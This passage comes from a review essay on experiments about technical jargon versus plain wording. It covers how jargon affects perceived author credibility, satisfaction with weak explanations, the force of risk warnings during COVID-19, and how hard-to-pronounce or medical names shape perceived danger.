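| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |

When the text fitted their beliefs, students rated the easy version's author 1.45 points more credible, or about 0.9 standard deviations. They also agreed more, felt surer of their judgement and were less inclined to consult an expert. (Scharrer and colleagues reverse the result about consulting an expert at one point, but their averages and discussion both match the result given here.) When the text contradicted their beliefs, the wording made no detectable difference to any of these ratings. The researchers conclude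 that the easiness effect applies only to claims people already accept, perhaps because a claim that challenges their beliefs reminds them how little they know.

That conclusion is well supported for the author's credibility. It is shakier for agreement, because the students had rated their agreement before reading, and chance differences in those first ratings affect the comparison. When the text fitted their beliefs, agreement rose by 0.05 points after the easy version and fell by 0.51 after the hard one, an advantage of 0.56 for easy wording. When the text contradicted their beliefs, agreement rose by 0.53 after the easy version and by 0.07 after the hard one, an advantage of 0.46. Easy wording seems to have helped an unwelcome claim about as much as a welcome one, though it didn't make an unwelcome claim's author any more credible.

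Students were also less convinced after reading the hard version of a text whose message they welcomed than they had been before. Writers who use heavy jargon may therefore lose some of the agreement they already had from a sympathetic audience.

After each text, the students wrote a letter to a fictitious friend explaining their verdict. When the text was a difficult version, over a third mentioned how hard it was to understand, compared with 14% and 7% for the two easy versions. So some readers know that difficulty is affecting them, whereas Thon and Jucks found that their participants did not. The results may differ because these texts were much harder, or because writing a letter made the students think about their reasons.

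Salzmann and colleagues review experiments that tried to remove the easiness effect. Telling readers that a claim was controversial, that the subject was complex, or that fact-checkers disputed the claim weakened the effect but did not remove it, and it appeared even when the source was obviously not credible. In an experiment of their own, Salzmann's team showed 179 people four animated summaries of scientific studies, based on either plain-language summaries or the original abstracts. The plain versions were easier to understand, made the studies seem more credible and made viewers more confident that they could evaluate them. First showing people a video designed to counter the effect made no difference.

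Whether the effect is harmful depends partly on whether the claim is true. Salzmann and colleagues note that more trust in sound research could be a benefit, and they worry more about readers who no longer feel the need to check the claims. Writers who want outsiders to take a risk seriously may welcome the extra agreement, but honest writers should also want readers to know that an argument they followed easily may still be wrong.

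### A larger test of plain wording

Julian Fick, Luca Rudolph and Friederike Hendriks tested both worries together in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*. They looked for a middle way that would make a text easier to understand without making its author seem less expert or its readers overconfident. Their 1,192 online participants read a text with more or less jargon, then reported how far they agreed with it, how certain they were, and whether they wanted to consult an expert. They also rated the author's expertise, integrity and benevolence.

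Plain wording did not make the author look less expert, and it did not produce the easiness effect. It raised ratings of the author's integrity and benevolence, as Zimmermann and Jucks had also found. The sample was large enough that a drop in perceived expertise close to the 0.47 standard deviations in the forum experiment would probably have shown up. SciComm Bites' *Can AI Make Science More Trustworthy?* describes David Markowitz's related finding that people thought scientists were more trustworthy after reading plain summaries written by AI.

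Fick and colleagues also tested explanations for a link between jargon and credibility. How easy the text felt statistically accounted for the link, while readers' judgements of their own understanding did not. This fits the idea that readers' feeling of ease carries over to their judgement of the author better than the idea that they overrate their own grasp of the subject. As in the Ohio State experiment, cause and effect could run the other way, since existing trust in scientists may have made the text feel easier.

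### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is that the gap in difficulty between the easy and hard versions varied across experiments. Before the climate experiment, Scharrer and colleagues had 26 students rate how understandable the texts were, and the two versions differed by 1.6 to 2.7 standard deviations. In the forum experiment, readers' ratings of their own understanding differed by about one standard deviation, and in the Ohio State experiment, ratings of how easy the text felt differed by 0.69. The scales aren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but the climate texts clearly had the largest gap. A very hard text may remind readers that they know too little about the subject, while a moderately technical one may only make the author sound more knowledgeable. Fick and colleagues set out to avoid jargon "appropriately", so their versions may have been closer in difficulty.

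Whether participants could compare texts may also have mattered. Those in the climate, forum and tabloid experiments read both easy and hard texts, and an author who writes "antihypertensive" stands out more beside one who writes "blood pressure-lowering". Participants in the study by Fick and colleagues read only one text. Comparison can't be the whole explanation, because Salzmann and colleagues showed each person only one kind of video and still found the easiness effect. Experiments with one version per reader are the better guide to blog posts and newspaper articles, which people usually read without a plain version beside them.

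The small size of some experiments is another reason for caution. Easy wording raised credibility or agreement in the experiments with 43, 73, 127 and 179 participants, but not in the forum experiment, which had 98, or in the two with over a thousand. In a small experiment, a weak effect usually reaches statistical significance only when chance has exaggerated it, and journals have tended to prefer significant results. But researchers have found the easiness effect in medicine, climate science, technology and psychology, and among students, the general public and professionals, so it is probably real, though probably smaller than the early experiments suggested.

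*Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2023) reports the other large experiment, which was preregistered. The researchers gave 1,467 lay readers four short research summaries each. Difficult writing often has a scientific style too, but the experiment varied the two separately. A more scientific style made both the author and the text seem more trustworthy. Easier writing made no difference to either, whatever the style.

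According to Salzmann and colleagues, the signs of science in an earlier experiment on scientific style included references and details of method. Technical articles tend to have these as well as hard words. When readers trust a technical text more than a popular one, the references may be the reason, and a writer can keep them while replacing the hard words. In the study by Jonas and colleagues, style mattered less to people who rely on their own opinions to decide what is true, and to those less inclined to check several sources.

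Audiences also differ in what they want from an expert. Zimmermann and Jucks cite a survey in which 77 of 250 patients preferred doctors to take the lead and keep to the medical facts, while the others preferred a more open, personal approach. Medical vocabulary also has a prestige that other jargon may lack, because most people have heard it from doctors they had reason to trust. Few people have heard "corrigible" in such a setting. The year of the study probably matters less, since Salzmann and colleagues found the easiness effect in the same year that Fick and colleagues did not find it.

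### Knowledge and good will

Readers can believe that an author knows the subject and still doubt the author's honesty. People see skilled salesmen this way, and a salesman gains little by sounding more knowledgeable.

In the forum experiment by Zimmermann and Jucks, technical wording made the author seem more knowledgeable, but Fick and colleagues, with a sample twelve times as large, found that plain wording did not make the author seem less knowledgeable. Thon and Jucks found that credentials raised perceived expertise. The results agree better on honesty and good will. Technical wording lowered ratings of the author's integrity in both the Thon and Jucks study and the forum experiment, where it also lowered ratings of benevolence. Fick and colleagues found that plain wording raised ratings of both integrity and benevolence.

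The remaining experiments changed trust but did not separate trust in the author's knowledge from trust in the author's honesty. Scharrer and colleagues asked their climate students a single question about how credible the author was, so the 1.45-point gain from easy wording could reflect either or both. Salzmann and colleagues asked about the credibility of the studies in the videos. The gain from scientific style in the experiment by Jonas and colleagues could also reflect either kind of trust, though references and details of method seem more likely to show that an author knows the subject than that he means well.

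## Experiments in which jargon makes weak explanations more satisfying

When researchers ask readers how satisfying an explanation is, rather than how easy it is to read or how honest its author seems, they often find that technical language raises the ratings. The increase is largest for explanations that explain almost nothing.

Much of the early evidence concerns neuroscience. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested whether irrelevant facts about the brain make people less critical of an explanation. For psychological findings such as the curse of knowledge, they wrote good explanations, which gave a reason, and bad ones, which only restated the finding. They added logically irrelevant mentions of the brain to some versions of each. According to Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure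 of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, these additions raised ratings of the bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts. Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect among laypeople. In their own online replication with 430 people, neuroscience mostly impressed the less expert readers. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013), Michael, Newman and colleagues ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people to check an earlier finding that a picture of a brain makes a text more credible, and found little or no effect. The appeal of neuroscience may not come from its jargon. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015), Weisberg and two colleagues compared neuroscience jargon with other references to the brain among 159 people and found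 no difference in ratings.

### Sparks from crushed candy

Francisco Cruz of the University of Lisbon and Tania Lombrozo of Princeton, the psychologist who wrote about hidden jargon, wanted to know why jargon helps in some experiments and hurts in others. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants recruited through the online platform Prolific. Cruz and Lombrozo preregistered all nine, recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

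Cruz and Lombrozo noticed that the two groups of researchers had used different methods. Psychologists who found that jargon helps had mostly added it to poor explanations and asked how satisfying the result was. Science communication researchers who found that jargon hurts had mostly substituted it for plain words in fairly complete explanations and asked how understandable the text was. Cruz and Lombrozo therefore varied the quality of the explanation and whether jargon was added or substituted, and asked both questions each time.

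Their first three experiments, each with more than 730 people, used three little-known subjects: the crystals called wine diamonds, a link between scented candles and bladder cancer, and hard candy that gives off light when crushed. Study 1A used circular explanations, which only restate what they are supposed to explain. The plain one for candy was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". A second version kept that sentence and added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light is in the form of electromagnetic waves. (Leptons are a family of particles that includes electrons.) A third version replaced the plain words with jargon: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released". The second version was longer than the plain one, and the third was about the same length.

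Study 1C used complete explanations, which describe each step from cause to effect. For example, crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, the static discharges energy, and the candy absorbs this energy and gives it off as visible light. Study 1B used what Cruz and Lombrozo call minimal explanations, which give part of the mechanism. Each participant read about all three subjects, each in a different version, and rated each explanation from 1 to 7.

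| Average rating, and change with jargon | Circular (1A) | Minimal (1B) | Complete (1C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, plain version | 2.81 | 3.91 | 4.40 |
| Change with added jargon | +0.68 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Change with replacement jargon | +0.40 | −0.31 | −0.39 |
| Comprehensibility, plain version | 4.25 | 4.82 | 5.23 |
| Change with added jargon | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.60 | −0.55 |
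| Change with replacement jargon | −0.48 | −0.94 | −0.83 |

Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular, and the larger gain was 0.68 points, a little over a third of a standard deviation. It never made an explanation easier to understand. When jargon replaced plain words in circular explanations, readers found them harder to understand than the plain versions but more satisfying.

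Jargon also raises satisfaction less than explaining something does. Circular explanations with added jargon averaged 3.49 for satisfaction, while plain minimal explanations averaged 3.91 and plain complete ones 4.40. Adding jargon closed less than half of the gap between circular and complete explanations. The three experiments had different participants, but the comparison is reasonable because Cruz and Lombrozo recruited them in the same way within a few weeks and asked about the same three subjects.

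Jargon also changed what readers thought of their own judgement. *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality* (2024), Cruz and Lombrozo's earlier summary of these three experiments, lists jargon's effects on readers' confidence and on their deference to experts among its harms, and reports that they appeared however complete the explanation was. Readers of jargon were more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether the explanation was true, and by 2025 Cruz and Lombrozo were calling this arguably a good thing. This is the counterpart of the easiness effect, in which readers of simpler texts feel less need to consult an expert. So a reader can be satisfied with an explanation and still want to check it.

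### Filling the gap

Cruz and Lombrozo think laypeople can tell that a plain circular explanation lacks a reason, such as when they read that crushed candy gives off light because it is crushed. Once the text mentions colliding leptons, the reader assumes that the leptons are the reason, without knowing what they are. A complete explanation already gives the reason, so jargon only makes the text harder.

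Readers who find a weak explanation more satisfying when it contains jargon are not necessarily foolish. Most people rely on others to know what base excision repair is (cells use it to mend damaged DNA), and a writer who uses the term probably does know. Readers treat the term as a sign of knowledge that somebody else has. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, an earlier paper by Weisberg and colleagues, mentions a related finding that people prefer explanations that include an empty label for the thing explained.

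To test the idea, Cruz and Lombrozo asked 1,014 people in Study 2A to what extent each explanation had gaps, meaning that it lacked information a complete explanation would need. They also added two topics, greenhouse gases from food waste and the relationship between cities and climate change. Adding jargon to circular explanations made people see fewer gaps and raised satisfaction by 0.80 points. Adding it to complete explanations had a weaker effect on perceived gaps and changed satisfaction by −0.04 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. For circular explanations, perceived gaps accounted for a bit more than half of the gain in satisfaction, with an indirect effect of 0.48 points and a direct effect of 0.37.

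The calculation is weaker evidence than it looks, because saying an explanation "has gaps" is close to saying it "is not satisfying", and participants answered the two questions one after the other on the same page. If two questions measure nearly the same opinion, the answers to one will account for the answers to the other, whatever produced the opinion. The comparison between circular and complete explanations is better evidence because it doesn't depend on which judgment readers made first.

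A different objection is that the jargon might really explain something. "Charged leptons collide" says a little more than "candy is crushed", and a reader who half remembers school physics could learn from it. To test this, Cruz and Lombrozo had 509 people in Study 2B read circular explanations with invented words, made by rearranging the letters of the real jargon ("hydrolysis" became "dryholysis"). These words explain nothing, but explanations that contained them still seemed more satisfying than the plain ones and seemed to have fewer gaps.

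However, the invented words worked less well than the real ones. Adding the direct and indirect effects gives a gain of about 0.42 points for invented jargon, against about 0.85 for real jargon in Study 2A, which covered the same five subjects. The comparison is rough because the participants were different, but it suggests that invented jargon produces about half the benefit. The other half may come from words that readers partly recognise, such as "repair" and "electromagnetic", which would partly fit the objection.

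Study 2C came closer to ordinary reading by showing its 1,012 participants the explanations as posts on X, with made-up usernames and random numbers of likes. Cruz and Lombrozo removed the remaining clues to meaning, so that "base excision repair" became "bensatonicity". Each person rated only one post, with or without invented jargon, and was not asked how much jargon it contained. In the earlier experiments, participants answered that question first, which may have made them look for jargon. Jargon still raised satisfaction by about 0.29 points, and perceived gaps accounted for the whole increase.

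The effect is about 0.16 standard deviations, if ratings varied as much as in Study 1A. This small effect is the best estimate of what wholly meaningless jargon does for a short post. It may be a little smaller in real life, because participants first saw two other posts, one with jargon and one without, and read the rated post twice.

### Why expertise is not the whole story

Jargon may make a writer look like an expert, but that doesn't seem to be enough to make an explanation more satisfying. In Study 2A, Cruz and Lombrozo also asked how much expertise the source had. Jargon raised that rating, as technical wording had in the forum experiment by Zimmermann and Jucks, and it did so for both circular and complete explanations. But it didn't make the complete explanations more satisfying, even though their ratings had room to rise. Complete explanations in Study 1C averaged only about 4.4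 out of 7.

Perceived expertise could still explain some of the gain in satisfaction. In Study 1C, adding jargon lowered the comprehensibility of complete explanations by 0.55 points but that of circular ones by only 0.10. Readers of the complete explanations might have been more impressed by the writer but more irritated by the text, so that the two effects cancelled out. Cruz and Lombrozo also found that jargon raised perceived expertise more for circular explanations than for complete ones. But expertise doesn't explain well what happened next, when the researchers got people to look harder at the explanations without telling them anything new about the writer.

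### Getting readers to notice the gap

In Study 3A, 1,026 people read an explanation, rated it, spent at least 30 seconds trying to answer a question about it, and then rated the explanation again. After reading about scented candles, for example, they had to answer "How do dangerous chemicals induce changes in cell replication?" Only the complete explanations, not the circular ones, contained the answer.

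Trying to answer the question reduced the advantage that jargon gave circular explanations. Circular explanations with jargon scored about 0.96 points higher for satisfaction than plain ones before the question, and about 0.55 higher afterwards. (The published model gives an average advantage of 0.75 across the two ratings and a drop of 0.41 between them.) About half of the drop came from lower ratings of the explanations with jargon. The rest came from the plain circular explanations becoming more satisfying, by nearly 0.2 points, which Cruz and Lombrozo had not predicted. For complete explanations, the question made no detectable difference to the advantage of jargon, which was tiny to begin with.

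Writing an explanation reduced the appeal of jargon more than a question did. In Study 3B, 512 people read four circular explanations, two with jargon and two without, then explained each subject in their own words and rated the originals again. Satisfaction with the jargon versions fell by 0.42 points, about twice the drop after a question, while satisfaction with the plain versions rose by 0.13. The advantage of jargon fell from about 1.09 points to 0.54. Neither task removed the advantage, and nobody rated the explanations twice without doing a task in between, so part of the change may come from being asked again.

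Participants also predicted, before and after writing their own explanation, how good another person would think it was. After reading a version with jargon, such as one that mentioned charged leptons to explain why candy sparks, they at first expected to do about 0.83 points better than after reading a plain version. Once they had written their explanation, that advantage fell to about 0.23 points.

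Cruz and Lombrozo looked at the 374 participants who had made a proper attempt, without copying from the internet or refusing to answer. Only 22.3% of the explanations these participants wrote after reading jargon contained any jargon. This must be partly because participants were told to use their own words. Still, if most people repeat a technical explanation without the technical words, they pass on very little when the explanation contained nothing else.

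In Study 4, 421 new people rated the quality of these participant-written explanations. Explanations that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than those by people who had read a plain version. Explanations that dropped the jargon scored only 0.14 points higher, which was not statistically significant. So a listener who repeats "base excision repair" gets some of the credit that the original writer got. However, the researchers did not decide who kept the jargon, so the people who kept it may have been better writers or known more biology, and the true effect of the words could be smaller.

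Cruz and Lombrozo had expected people who read jargon to overestimate how good others would find their explanations, but people in every group underestimated it. Jargon seems instead to have made people worse at judging which explanations were better. Among people who dropped the jargon, predictions made before writing were almost unrelated to the ratings their explanations later received (r = .06, p = .160), and predictions made after writing were only weakly related to them (r = .16). The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the rest.

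### How the positive and negative results fit together

The older experiments disagree largely because they tested different uses of jargon and asked different questions. The neuroscience experiments found their clearest gains when they added technical language to circular explanations and asked how satisfying they were. Cruz and Lombrozo also found their largest gain, 0.68 points, with this combination. The Ohio State researchers instead replaced plain words with jargon in fairly informative paragraphs and asked how easy they were to read. When Cruz and Lombrozo replaced plain words with jargon in complete explanations, comprehensibility fell by 0.83 points, or about half a standard deviation, which is close to the 0.69 drop in felt ease at Ohio State.

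Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, but not minimal or complete ones. For all three types, explanations in which jargon replaced the plain words were rated about 0.3 points less satisfying than those in which it was added to them, and about 0.3 to 0.4 points less comprehensible. When jargon is added, readers still have the plain sentence. The added versions were also longer, by roughly ten words for circular explanations, and *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* reports that people find longer explanations more satisfying, whether or not they mention the brain. Length can't be the main reason for the gain from jargon, though, because replacement jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations without making them longer.

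The easiness effect also fits this account, because the hard texts in those experiments were real arguments with jargon in place of plain words, the same combination that lowered satisfaction by 0.39 points.

The replication by Väth and colleagues fits less well. In their online experiment, neuroscience language raised ratings among people with little expertise, but they found no sign that the increase depended on whether the explanation was good or bad. With 430 participants they could have missed a difference, and Study 2A, with more than twice as many people, found a clear one. Väth and colleagues also ran a version in lectures for biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen from 2008 to 2022, using only the curse-of-knowledge example. On a scale from −2 to 2, the 887 students rated the good explanation 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, and the bad explanation −0.04 without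 it and 0.07 with it. Irrelevant neuroscience thus lowered their ratings of the good explanation and barely changed their ratings of the bad one. However, the students were young scientists, and the classroom results were not statistically tested.

Ratings also depended heavily on the subject being explained. In the online experiment, they varied about as much between the 18 psychological findings as between good and bad explanations. Cruz and Lombrozo used three subjects in their first experiments and five later, all from natural science and mostly unfamiliar, and they acknowledge that they can't be sure the results hold for all scientific content. The invented explanations were also very short, such as a circular one of twenty words. A real article usually has some parts that explain and others that only sound as if they do, and nobody in these experiments read anything like that.

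People can also find an explanation satisfying without agreeing with it or changing what they do. Someone can find an account of scented candles satisfying and keep burning them. Cruz and Lombrozo asked people for their opinions of explanations but did not track what they did afterward, and they call the practical consequences largely an open question. Research on brain images is a reason for caution, because ten experiments by Michael and colleagues did not bear out the images' reputation for persuading people.

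Finally, the gap can only be filled if readers think the jargon is real. Cruz and Lombrozo say their findings probably depend on participants assuming that the terms were legitimate and relevant, and that better-informed or more sceptical people might react differently. Their participants had little reason to doubt the terms, because even "dryholysis" sounds like real chemistry in a sentence about food waste.

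## Experiments on technical language in warnings and health risks

Participants in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments didn't have to act on the explanations of sparking candy. But for a warning to work, readers have to believe that something is dangerous and usually do something about it. Jargon could weaken a warning by making it tiring to read, or strengthen it if a technical name makes the danger sound worse.

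### Warnings about COVID-19, floods and emergencies

Shulman and Bullock ran their experiment on emergency messages between 24 March and 4 April 2020, when most American states were in the early stages of lockdown. They recruited 393 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each person read about one of three subjects: COVID-19, flood risk, or the federal government's policy for national emergencies. Every message described the subject in 105 words and then listed safety advice. Half the readers got a description with 20 technical terms, and the other half got one with plain equivalents.

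The researchers expected jargon to matter least for COVID-19. They relied on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from the 1980s, which holds that people who want to get a question right weigh a message's content, while people who care less go by surface features, such as how hard the text feels to read. In March 2020 Americans had strong reasons to care about the virus and much weaker ones to care about federal emergency policy.

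Riggs, Bullock and Shulman (2021), in *The Interplay of Jargon, Motivation, and Fatigue While Processing COVID-19 Crisis Communication*, repeated the experiment with 1,830 people over three rounds in May, October and December 2020, with new participants each time. The jargon version called the virus a "zoonotic pathogen", and the plain version called it a "germ transmitted from animals to humans". The table shows how much jargon changed people's ratings of how easy the message was to process, on a seven-point scale.

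| Experiment | COVID-19 | Flood risk | Emergency policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2020, 393 people | +0.11 (not significant) | −0.47 | −0.74 |
| May–December 2020, 1,830 people | −0.25 | −0.44 | −0.57 |

In the early weeks, jargon made no detectable difference to how easy people found the COVID-19 message. It made the flood message harder by about 0.36 standard deviations and the emergency policy message harder by about 0.57. In the second experiment, the effects fell in the same order with smaller gaps between them, but jargon also made the COVID-19 message harder, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In both experiments, only the COVID-19 and policy effects clearly differed. The flood effect fell between them and couldn't be reliably distinguished from either.

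It is less clear that motivation explains the contrast. Neither experiment measured readers' motivation, though Riggs and colleagues asked how urgent each subject seemed. COVID-19 scored 5.96 out of 7, well above flooding (5.06) and emergency policy (5.00). Flooding was meant to be the moderately urgent subject, but readers rated it no more urgent than the policy.

Shulman and Bullock acknowledge familiarity as a rival explanation. By late March, people had been reading about the virus for weeks and may have known more of the words. The plain COVID-19 message in the second experiment also began with "Severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2", so the plain and jargon versions may have differed less than they did for the other topics. The theory would most naturally predict that motivated readers find jargon harder to read but don't hold that against the message. But readers of the COVID-19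 message didn't find the jargon harder, which fits familiarity with the words at least as well as strong motivation.

Other research on the question is scarce. *Health authorities' health risk communication with the public during pandemics*, a 2021 review, found four studies with results on jargon. Only one was an experiment, and it is the first of the two described above. Another of the four found that US health officials had adjusted the jargon in their guidance to suit different audiences, but that dense pages of text still made the guidance hard to understand.

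### Credibility and perceived risk

Shulman and Bullock conclude that jargon made the flood and policy messages less persuasive. That is true of the indirect effects through felt ease. For the flood message, the indirect effect lowered credibility by 0.16 points, but the direct effect raised it by 0.35, which leaves a rise of 0.19 points. The same sums for all the subjects and outcomes look like this:

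| Total change with jargon (seven-point scales) | COVID-19 | Flood risk | Emergency policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to the message | −0.35 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Credibility of the message | +0.40 | +0.19 | +0.13 |
| Perceived risk to society | +0.35 | +0.25 | +0.19 |
| Perceived danger to oneself | −0.04 | +0.18 | +0.30 |

The model assumes the same direct effect for every subject, so the averages across the table are more reliable than the separate columns. On average, jargon raised credibility by about 0.24 points and perceived risk to society by about 0.26, each a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. These increases are only a little more than twice the likely sampling error, so they could easily shrink if the experiment were repeated. Still, people who read jargon seem to have found the warnings harder to read, somewhat more believable and somewhat more alarming. The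 forum readers who thought technical wording showed expertise may have been reacting in the same way.

In the second experiment, as in the first, jargon made the text feel harder to read, which indirectly lowered perceived risk to society by 0.06 points. Riggs and colleagues call this surprising, since they had expected a hard text to make its subject feel riskier. Bullock and colleagues had found such a rise, of 0.11 points, for self-driving cars and the other new technologies. Both results make sense if difficulty makes readers resist whatever the author is arguing for. The technology paragraphs were mostly favourable, so resisting them meant seeing more risk, whereas resisting a flood warning means seeing less.

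People who found the text easier thought the danger to society was greater but rated their own danger lower. It isn't obvious why clear prose would have both effects. Careless answering may be part of the explanation, because it can create correlations between answers that have little to do with the text. Riggs and colleagues asked participants how often they had suffered a fatal heart attack while watching television in the past year, and about 24% gave an answer other than "never". Whether people passed this check explained roughly a fifth of the variation in how easy they found the text, while jargon explained about 4%.

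### As the pandemic wore on

In May 2020 jargon had practically no indirect effect on any of the four outcomes for COVID-19, which agrees with the first experiment, but by the autumn it had some. The size of the indirect effect on resistance was 0.04 points in May, 0.45 in October and 0.30 in December.

Riggs and colleagues proposed two explanations for a change in jargon's effects over time. If people grow tired of a crisis, jargon should matter more as the months pass. If they respond to the current threat, jargon should matter most when the virus is receding. The result depended on how the researchers handled participants who had failed the heart-attack question. When the analysis adjusted for failing it, jargon had its clearest effects in October, which the researchers took as support for the threat explanation because cases had levelled off by then. Without the adjustment, the effects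 were clearest in December, when cases were highest, which supports the fatigue explanation.

The threat explanation fits the May result poorly. The United States was recording about 21,000 cases a day then, against 59,000 in October and 227,000 in December, so jargon should have had its largest effect in May, but its effect was smallest then. Testing was scarcer in May, so the true gap in cases was smaller. The October and December estimates for resistance also have wide, overlapping margins of error, so the data don't show when the effect peaked. They do suggest that whatever protected the COVID-19 message from jargon in spring had weakened by autumn.

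That suggests familiarity isn't the whole explanation. If it were, jargon should have done less and less harm as terms such as "social distancing" became better known over the year. Fatigue fits better, and there is separate evidence that it was real. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* draws on surveys of more than 34,000 people in Denmark and Germany, and it includes losing the will to keep oneself informed as part of pandemic fatigue. An urgent subject may therefore make readers more tolerant of technical language, but probably for months at most.

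### Names that are hard to pronounce

While the COVID-19 experiments tested whole messages, other researchers have tested whether a hard-to-pronounce name alone makes something seem dangerous. In *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, Song and Schwarz (2009) asked 20 students to rate the harmfulness of ten invented food additives with 12-letter names. Five names were fairly easy to pronounce, such as Magnalroxate, and five were hard, such as Hnegripitrom. On a scale from 1 to 7, students gave the additives with hard names an average rating of 4.12, compared with 3.70 for those with easy names. With 15 new students the gap was wider, 4.76 against 3.68, and the additives with hard names also seemed newer. Song and Schwarz conclude that people take difficulty as a sign that something is unfamiliar, and unfamiliarity as a sign that it is unsafe.

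Song and Schwarz also tested whether people simply dislike hard names and think the worst of anything that has one. They gave 35 students a list of amusement-park rides with Native American names. Some students imagined looking for exciting rides, and others imagined feeling unwell and wanting to avoid rides that would make them sick. Students rated the rides with hard names as more adventurous (4.04 against 3.06) and more likely to cause sickness (4.35 against 3.02). Simple dislike should have made those rides seem duller, so the names seem to have raised the sense of risk, whether or not the risk was welcome.

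All this evidence came from 70 students and 16 names. The statistics treated those names as the only ones of interest, so they couldn't show whether other hard names would have the same effect. Bahník's doctoral thesis, *Processing fluency and judgment* (2016), describes experiments with Marek Vranka that tested this. Bahník and Vranka changed two letters at random in the 12-letter names of real medicines, producing 50 new names such as Enzalutmmide. They then asked 572 people to rate ten names each, drawn at random from the new and original ones.

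With the original names, each extra point of difficulty on a five-point scale was associated with 0.48 points more perceived harm. With the new names, the increase was 0.11, with a margin of error from −0.16 to 0.39. In a Czech laboratory experiment with 186 people after exclusions, the increases were 0.15 for the original names and 0.03 for another set of new ones. The difference between the results for the original and new names was not statistically significant in either experiment, so the new names may have had a weak effect that the researchers missed.

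The Czech participants also judged how new each additive was. Hard names made additives seem newer by almost the same amount in the original set of names (0.23 points) as in the new set (0.20). The first step in Song and Schwarz's explanation, that people take hard names as a sign of novelty, therefore held up. But with the new set, participants didn't go on to conclude that novel things are dangerous.

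Results for criminals' names were even less consistent. Bahník and Vranka suspected that a familiar name might signal danger when people mostly hear about the worst cases. One experiment seemed to confirm this: participants judged criminals with easy-to-pronounce names to be more dangerous. When the researchers replaced two of the ten names and asked new participants, the effect reversed.

In the last experiment in Bahník and Vranka's *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky* (2017), new names did produce the original effect, but only when the harder names were also longer. Length may also explain the amusement-park result, since the hard ride names averaged about 11 letters and the easy ones about seven.

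Experiments with drug names give more support to the idea that hard names make things seem riskier. *Fluency of Pharmaceutical Drug Names Predicts Perceived Hazardousness* (Dohle and Siegrist, 2014) reports three experiments in which drugs with complex names seemed more hazardous and people were less willing to buy them. However, *The malleable effect of name fluency on pharmaceutical drug perception* reports that the effect of a hard name depends on whether people first judge how risky the drug is or how advanced it is. This resembles the finding that an awkward menu font made diners think of an expensive restaurant. Also, when patients judged brand names of drugs for their own condition, they did not think the drugs with hard names were riskier.

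A name that is hard to pronounce can probably make a thing seem more dangerous, but the effect depends so much on which names and questions a study uses that writers shouldn't count on it. A term can also be easy to pronounce but hard to understand, as "vigilance decrement" is for most readers.

### Medical names for everyday complaints

A medical name for a known complaint is closer to jargon, because it has a plain equivalent. Young, Norman and Humphreys (2008), in *The Role of Medical Language in Changing Public Perceptions of Illness*, gave each of 52 Canadian psychology students a list of conditions, with either the medical or the everyday name for each one. Eight were complaints whose medical names had become popular only in the previous ten years, such as "seborrheic dermatitis" for dandruff and "erectile dysfunction disorder" for impotence. The other eight were established diseases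 with two common names, such as "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack".

| Average rating | Medical name | Everyday name |
|---|---|---|
| Recently medicalised: seriousness (1–10) | 4.95 | 3.77 |
| Recently medicalised: how clearly it is a disease (1–4) | 2.47 | 1.83 |
| Recently medicalised: cases expected per 1,000 students in a year | 68 | 122 |
| Established: seriousness (1–10) | 6.46 | 6.90 |
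| Established: how clearly it is a disease (1–4) | 2.51 | 2.67 (not significant) |

For the recently medicalised complaints, the medical name added 1.18 points of seriousness, roughly 0.6 standard deviations. It also made them seem more like diseases and rarer. For the established diseases, the everyday name seemed more serious, by 0.44 points. (The paper's figures for how common students thought the established diseases were contradict one another, so the table leaves them out.)

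Young and colleagues think that medical names influence how people see conditions about which public opinion is still forming. Another explanation also fits the ratings. Students who don't recognise a name have to guess, and guesses tend to land near the middle of the scale. That would raise the rating of dandruff, lower the rating of a stroke (listed as "cerebrovascular accident") and leave the ratings of moderately serious diseases about the same. When the researchers analysed only the four milder established conditions, such as sore throat and coeliac disease, they found no significant difference in rated seriousness between the medical and everyday names.

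One result counts against guessing as the explanation. Half the students also read a short description of each condition, with its symptoms and how common it was, so they had less need to guess. The researchers found no sign that this weakened the effect of the medical name, although with about 26 students in each half they could have missed a moderate difference. The descriptions had a larger effect than the names. They lowered the average seriousness rating of the recently medicalised complaints from 5.25 to 3.47, about one and a half times the gain from a medical name. A writer can apparently explain a technical term and keep some of the seriousness it adds, but the explanation may lower seriousness by more than the term raised it.

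A newer experiment shows that a name can sound technical without sounding serious. *Effect of diagnostic labelling on management intentions for non‐specific low back pain* (2022) randomly assigned people different diagnoses for the same back pain and had them rate how serious it seemed from 0 to 10. "Non-specific LBP" averaged 4.1, "lumbar sprain" 4.2 and "episode of back pain" 4.5, while "disc bulge" averaged 5.9, "arthritis" 6.3 and "degeneration" 6.6. The largest gap is about one standard deviation, which is more than the gap between medical and everyday names in the Canadian study. "Lumbar sprain" is more technical than "arthritis", but it suggests something that will heal. People seem to respond mainly to what they think a name means, so a technical name for a danger will sound worse only if readers think it means something bad.

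### Perceived danger, credibility and action

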